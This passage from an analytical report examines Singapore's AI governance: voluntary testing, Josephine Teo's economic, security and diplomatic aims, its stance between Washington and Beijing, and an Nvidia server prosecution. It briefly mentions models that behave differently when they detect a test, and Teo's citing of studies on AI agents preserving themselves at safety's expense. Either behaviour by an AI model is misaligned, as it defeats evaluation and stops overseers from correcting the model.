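These services are voluntary. A company with a dangerous product can skip the tests or keep the report private, and the companies that volunteer are probably those that expect to do well. IMDA responded, in the 2023 release that Microsoft reproduced, that testing tools and standards have to be ready before regulation can work, and that most were still under development. The language exercise partly supports this, because a regulator would struggle to defend a pass mark if the automatic grader was wrong about almost a fifth of the answers in Japanese.

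Immature testing methods are a reason not to set a pass mark, but a government can still require a test and ask to see the results. Accreditation removes one practical obstacle to this, since a regulator can hardly require outside tests when nobody knows which testers are competent.

The other common worry is that Google, Microsoft and IBM, which sell AI systems, help set the direction of the Foundation, which develops tests for such systems. But the Foundation publishes its tools as open source, so outsiders can inspect a test and show if it is too easy. IMDA owns the Foundation, and separate firms do the testing in the Sandbox. The three companies also have expertise that IMDA would find hard to get elsewhere.

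These measures are a decent safeguard against a member rigging a test. They do less about the choice of what to test, because publishing the code of existing tests doesn't fill the gaps between them. The Foundation has concentrated on applications, so in practice the hospital or bank has to show that its chatbot is reliable, while the company that built the underlying model gets much less scrutiny. That suits the model developers in the Foundation's top tier. It also suits Singapore, where far more companies use models than build them, and the government would quite possibly have made the same choice without the developers' involvement.

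### Applications and frontier models

The safety institute works more closely with frontier models than the Foundation does, but mostly through access available to outsiders. It used publicly downloadable models for the language exercise and the developers' ordinary APIs for the test with South Korea. In November 2024, IMDA also had more than 50 people from nine countries test four models, including Anthropic's Claude, for cultural stereotypes, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

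Participants at the 2025 conference were mostly concerned with the frontier models themselves. Testing the hospital's chatbot can catch a wrong dose, but it would not show whether the underlying model behaves differently when it detects a test.

This is evidence that the government didn't hold the 2025 meeting simply to show off its own work. A conference on testing applications would have done that better, and the government had plenty to show there. It invited people who knew much more about frontier models than its own institutes did. By May 2026 the organisers had brought the two subjects together. Teo announced the accreditation of application testers at the ISE, and the Foundation gathered its testers and their clients in the same week.

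## Josephine Teo's aims and the claim to neutrality

Josephine Teo has been the main person to explain why Singapore wanted frontier AI specialists at its conferences. She gives economic, security and diplomatic reasons, and stresses different ones to different audiences.

### Having little say

On 26 April 2025, a week before a general election, Teo opened the second conference by saying that citizens choose their government but have little say over who shapes AI, although they will live with the results. She argued that Singapore could still "contribute constructively and not just comment from the sidelines". She also complained that important safety research often fails to reach policymakers because researchers and policymakers have too few ways of working together.

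Teo hoped that a meeting of digital ministers the following month would help. She chaired that closed-door meeting, which ministers and officials from 18 countries and international organisations attended, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025). They discussed the science of AI safety, so the government did follow up, though holding a discussion is less than adopting a policy.

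In February 2026, Teo used aviation to explain to an audience in India why a country that builds no frontier models would care about their safety (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). She said that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but still has to care about aircraft manufacturing, maintenance and air traffic control, because millions of people pass through its airport.

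The comparison with an air hub explains Singapore's interest well but overstates its power. An aviation authority can inspect an aircraft and refuse to let it land. Teo warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that countries may come to rely on AI systems that they "do not control and cannot fully inspect". A country in that position has even more reason than an air hub to get the developers talking to each other, because it can do little except try to persuade them.

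In Geneva in July 2026, Teo gave her most direct explanation of the meetings. In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue* (2026), she said that much about AI risks was still unknown and that Singapore had "therefore" hosted the scientific exchange. That would explain why the government asked its guests for research priorities rather than rules.

### Safety as a selling point

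Teo made the economic case most fully in her May 2026 speech. She said some countries compete in AI on market size, and others on computing power or access to capital. Singapore cannot outspend the biggest of them, so it would offer an environment of trust. Teo called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She suggested that a company deciding where to build a research centre should consider stability and good governance as well as talent and infrastructure.

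She has also argued that people will not use AI they distrust. In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI* (2025), she said that once AI causes harm and people grow wary, the lost momentum is hard to recover. A year later she told a summit in Jakarta that AI was reaching millions of people without anyone being sure it had passed proper tests. AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026) reports that the government was working with developers on "nutrition labels", which would state an application's purpose and limits. The labels would probably be voluntary at first.

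The argument about users is stronger than the one about investors. A hospital that doubts a chatbot won't buy it. But a company might choose Singapore for its engineers or its light regulation, and Teo named no company that had come because of safety. She said only that a trusted ecosystem "may ultimately become more attractive" than a fast-moving one. The economic case is also stronger for testing applications than for research on controlling frontier models.

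### Access and dependence

In her May 2026 speech, Teo said that AI makes scams more convincing and cyber attacks easier to carry out and harder to detect. She added that attacks might be only the beginning, and cited studies suggesting that some AI agents try to preserve themselves at the expense of safety. In NAIS 2.0, the government had listed loss of control among people's "fears". Two and a half years later, Teo presented it as a concern that experts had raised and research had begun to support.

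She also worried about dependence. A few companies and countries hold most of the world's advanced AI capability. If one of their systems fails, officials elsewhere may not know how it works or how its owner decided who could use it. AsiaOne reports that in Jakarta she recommended using a mix of suppliers to avoid relying too much on any one.

Yet Singapore also wants those suppliers to keep selling to it. In February 2026, a moderator in India asked Teo how a small state copes when the United States and China split technology between them. She replied, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI* (2026), that Singapore had to remain a "trusted node", meaning a place whose companies and people can keep using the most sophisticated technology because the technology's owners trust them not to abuse it. She said Singapore could keep that trust only by acting consistently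 and on principle.

The two aims conflict. Better access to the leading American models makes Singapore more dependent on them. Buying from China as well reduces that dependence, but may make American officials less willing to share their best technology. A safety conference helps with both aims, because it lets Singapore show that it takes misuse seriously while staying in contact with developers in both countries.

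### Small states together

The diplomatic reason is that small countries have more influence as a group. Teo said in May 2026 that they may not shape AI development individually, but together they can influence international norms and standards. She did not want them to be "passive consumers" of other countries' technology.

Singapore had already been organising such groups. In a parliamentary answer on 9 September 2026, MDDI (2026) cited the Forum of Small States, which dates from 1992, and the "digital pillar" that Singapore added to it a few years ago so that members could share experience. Singapore and Rwanda have also written an AI playbook for small states. Teo supports the United Nations for similar reasons. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* (2026), she said that AI governance was becoming fragmented, and that the UN had the legitimacy and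 broad membership to make different efforts compatible.

Singapore chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) working group on AI governance. ASEAN has extended its guide to AI governance and ethics to cover generative AI, and Teo said that its members hope to develop safety benchmarks that reflect the region's concerns.

Teo said at a panel that ASEAN should start with "near and present dangers", because her fellow ministers might lose interest if the conversation felt too theoretical. Her examples were AI-generated images that harm women and children, and the use of AI in cyber attacks. She added that few of the ministers were yet thinking about attacks on AI systems themselves. These near-term dangers differ somewhat from the concerns that dominate the Singapore Consensus, so Singapore can't simply present the scientists' priorities to its neighbours as a regional programme.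 It has to persuade ministers with more immediate problems that the research will eventually help them.

### The word "neutral"

Another minister, Chan Chun Sing, gave the description that best fits the popular picture of Singapore as a neutral convener. On 7 October 2024 Chan, then education minister, said that Singapore wanted to be seen as a "trusted and neutral place" for combining the best technology. *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration* (Chia, 2024) describes the speech in much the same words. Chan was talking about developing and using AI, and said nothing about hosting safety researchers. He had challenged a local university to run the best American and Chinese models side by side.

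Teo seems to avoid the word "neutrality", which does not appear in her opening speeches of 2025 and 2026, her three panel appearances in India or her Geneva statement. At the Fortune event in July 2025, the interviewer described Singapore's attitude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "more neutral" than America's. Teo said she would put it another way. Companies weigh a model's performance, security and resilience, she said, and some might well have concerns about DeepSeek. The interviewer then asked whether Singapore could remain non-aligned, like a "Switzerland of Asia". Teo replied that Singapore started from its own interests and tried to engage all countries, including China and the United States.

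Teo was blunter in India, where she said, "We are consistent in being pro-Singapore," and added that Singapore's choices sometimes align with one country and sometimes with many. She gave the example of 5G, where the government let mobile operators choose their equipment based on performance, security and resilience, within Singapore's rules.

A neutral state declines to take sides between rivals even when one offers better terms, whereas a state that consistently follows its own interests may side with Washington on one question and Beijing on the next. Both governments can still find the second state predictable if they understand what it wants. Simon Tay, chair of the Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA), a think tank, came closer to neutrality in January 2026. SIIA's *Singapore Institute of International Affairs Year Opener 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that the challenge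 was "not to choose sides" but to be open to all and trusted by as many as possible.

Singapore can host scientific meetings without being strictly neutral. Researchers from both countries need visas, a fair chance to speak and some confidence that the host won't use their attendance against them. Singapore can offer these even when it disagrees with either government about trade or defence.

### Dealings with Washington and Beijing

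Singapore has been even-handed at the conferences themselves. American and Chinese scientists helped plan the 2025 and 2026 meetings, and large companies from both countries contributed in 2026.

Singapore's official contacts are also fairly balanced. It has dialogues with the United States on critical and emerging technology and on cyber security, and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China that covered AI safety and governance in 2024. Yew (2026) reported from Beijing in November, in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, that IMDA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had matched their AI governance frameworks, about three years after IMDA's first crosswalk with the United States.

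The balance is harder to see in the coalitions each power has built. On 12 December 2025 Singapore joined the United States, Japan, Australia and others in signing the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led statement on technology and economic security. MDDI (2025) stressed that the declaration was not binding. When a member of parliament asked about its purpose, MDDI (2026) cited mutual benefit and possible opportunities in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure.

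Seven months later, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found China's alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US had drafted a letter telling 35 signatories of the declaration or a related statement that they could not also join the Chinese framework. The draft called a signature "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", as quoted in CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

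Singapore had an invitation to WAICO by then. MDDI said in September that the government would consider it alongside its wider dealings with China and other AI initiatives, and discouraged one-to-one comparisons between coalitions. That is partly fair, because signing a non-binding declaration commits a country to less than joining an intergovernmental organisation. Still, Singapore signed the American document at its first summit and was still considering the Chinese offer nearly two months after WAICO's founding. I think this fits Teo's "pro-Singapore" better than Chan's "neutral", since Singapore relies heavily on American companies for access to advanced chips and models.

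In November 2026 Lawrence Wong accepted that some separation might be inevitable in sensitive, high-end technology, but he wanted countries to remain free to choose for other technology. Yew reports that he gave self-driving cars as an example: two Chinese companies are running commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start there in 2028.

### Servers and chip rules

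Singapore's openness has also led to a prosecution over servers that may have contained Nvidia AI chips subject to American export controls. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports preliminary findings that the American firms Dell and Super Micro supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then exported them to Malaysia. By July 2026 the authorities had charged four companies and seized assets worth S$56 million. In November they brought 41 charges against a company director, the fifth person to face court (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Those charges concern 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

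The individuals are charged with fraud, money laundering and related offences. Singapore is applying its own law to alleged dishonesty, as any government might, regardless of who made the chips. But Hsiao (2026), in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, makes the link to American controls clear. The prosecutions also support Teo's promise that technology sent to Singapore will not be abused. They are better evidence than another speech would be, because a trading hub that prosecutes traders risks losing some business.

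Kevin Chen, an analyst at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on high-end chips, even at the expense of its partners. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* (2026), he considers the rules a greater worry for relations with Singapore than tariffs. If he is right, Singapore could do everything a trusted node should do and still lose access to these chips because of a decision it had no part in.

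### What a small convener can change

The same doubt applies to the conferences, because Singapore can bring American and Chinese scientists together but can't make either government fund the scientists' priorities or either country's companies slow down. The Consensus was not negotiated on behalf of governments, which probably made agreement easier but also means that no government has to honour it.

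Scholars have mostly discussed Singapore's influence in connection with WAICO. 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of foreign news reports, gives the views of two of them. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thought membership would give Singapore a greater say over AI standards if the organisation could do substantive work independently. Miguel Alberto Gomez, of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, saw membership as a way to obtain technology Singapore cannot develop and to rely less on America and its partners. Other analysts warned that Washington might respond with technology sanctions.

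The region may not follow Singapore's lead either. Five ASEAN members signed up to WAICO at its founding, while only Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, and ASEAN has no common position on either. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, which Wong sees as an opportunity to build bridges. The chairmanship will test whether Singapore can bring governments together as it has scientists.

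Teo's answer to such doubts is modest: she told the 2026 meeting that Singapore may never control the frontier of AI but can contribute to governance, cyber security and testing in real settings. She also said that she and Max Tegmark, one of the meeting's planners, had been discussing how timely the previous year's work had proved, and she mentioned offers of funding for research projects that the Consensus had made a priority. The funding matters more because, if it arrives, a country with no frontier developer will have had a limited but real influence on which safety problems researchers work on.

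Teo's speeches are weaker evidence of why the series first turned to safety. Only the April 2025 speech was given around the time of that change. She spoke of the trusted node and the value proposition about a year later, and the government may have found those reasons after making the decision. It is at least willing to defend them in public, sometimes to people who might have preferred other reasons. Teo told a room of safety researchers, for example, that safety would help Singapore attract business. The speeches cannot show what officials told each other when they chose the subject, or whether any one of these reasons would have been enough on its own.
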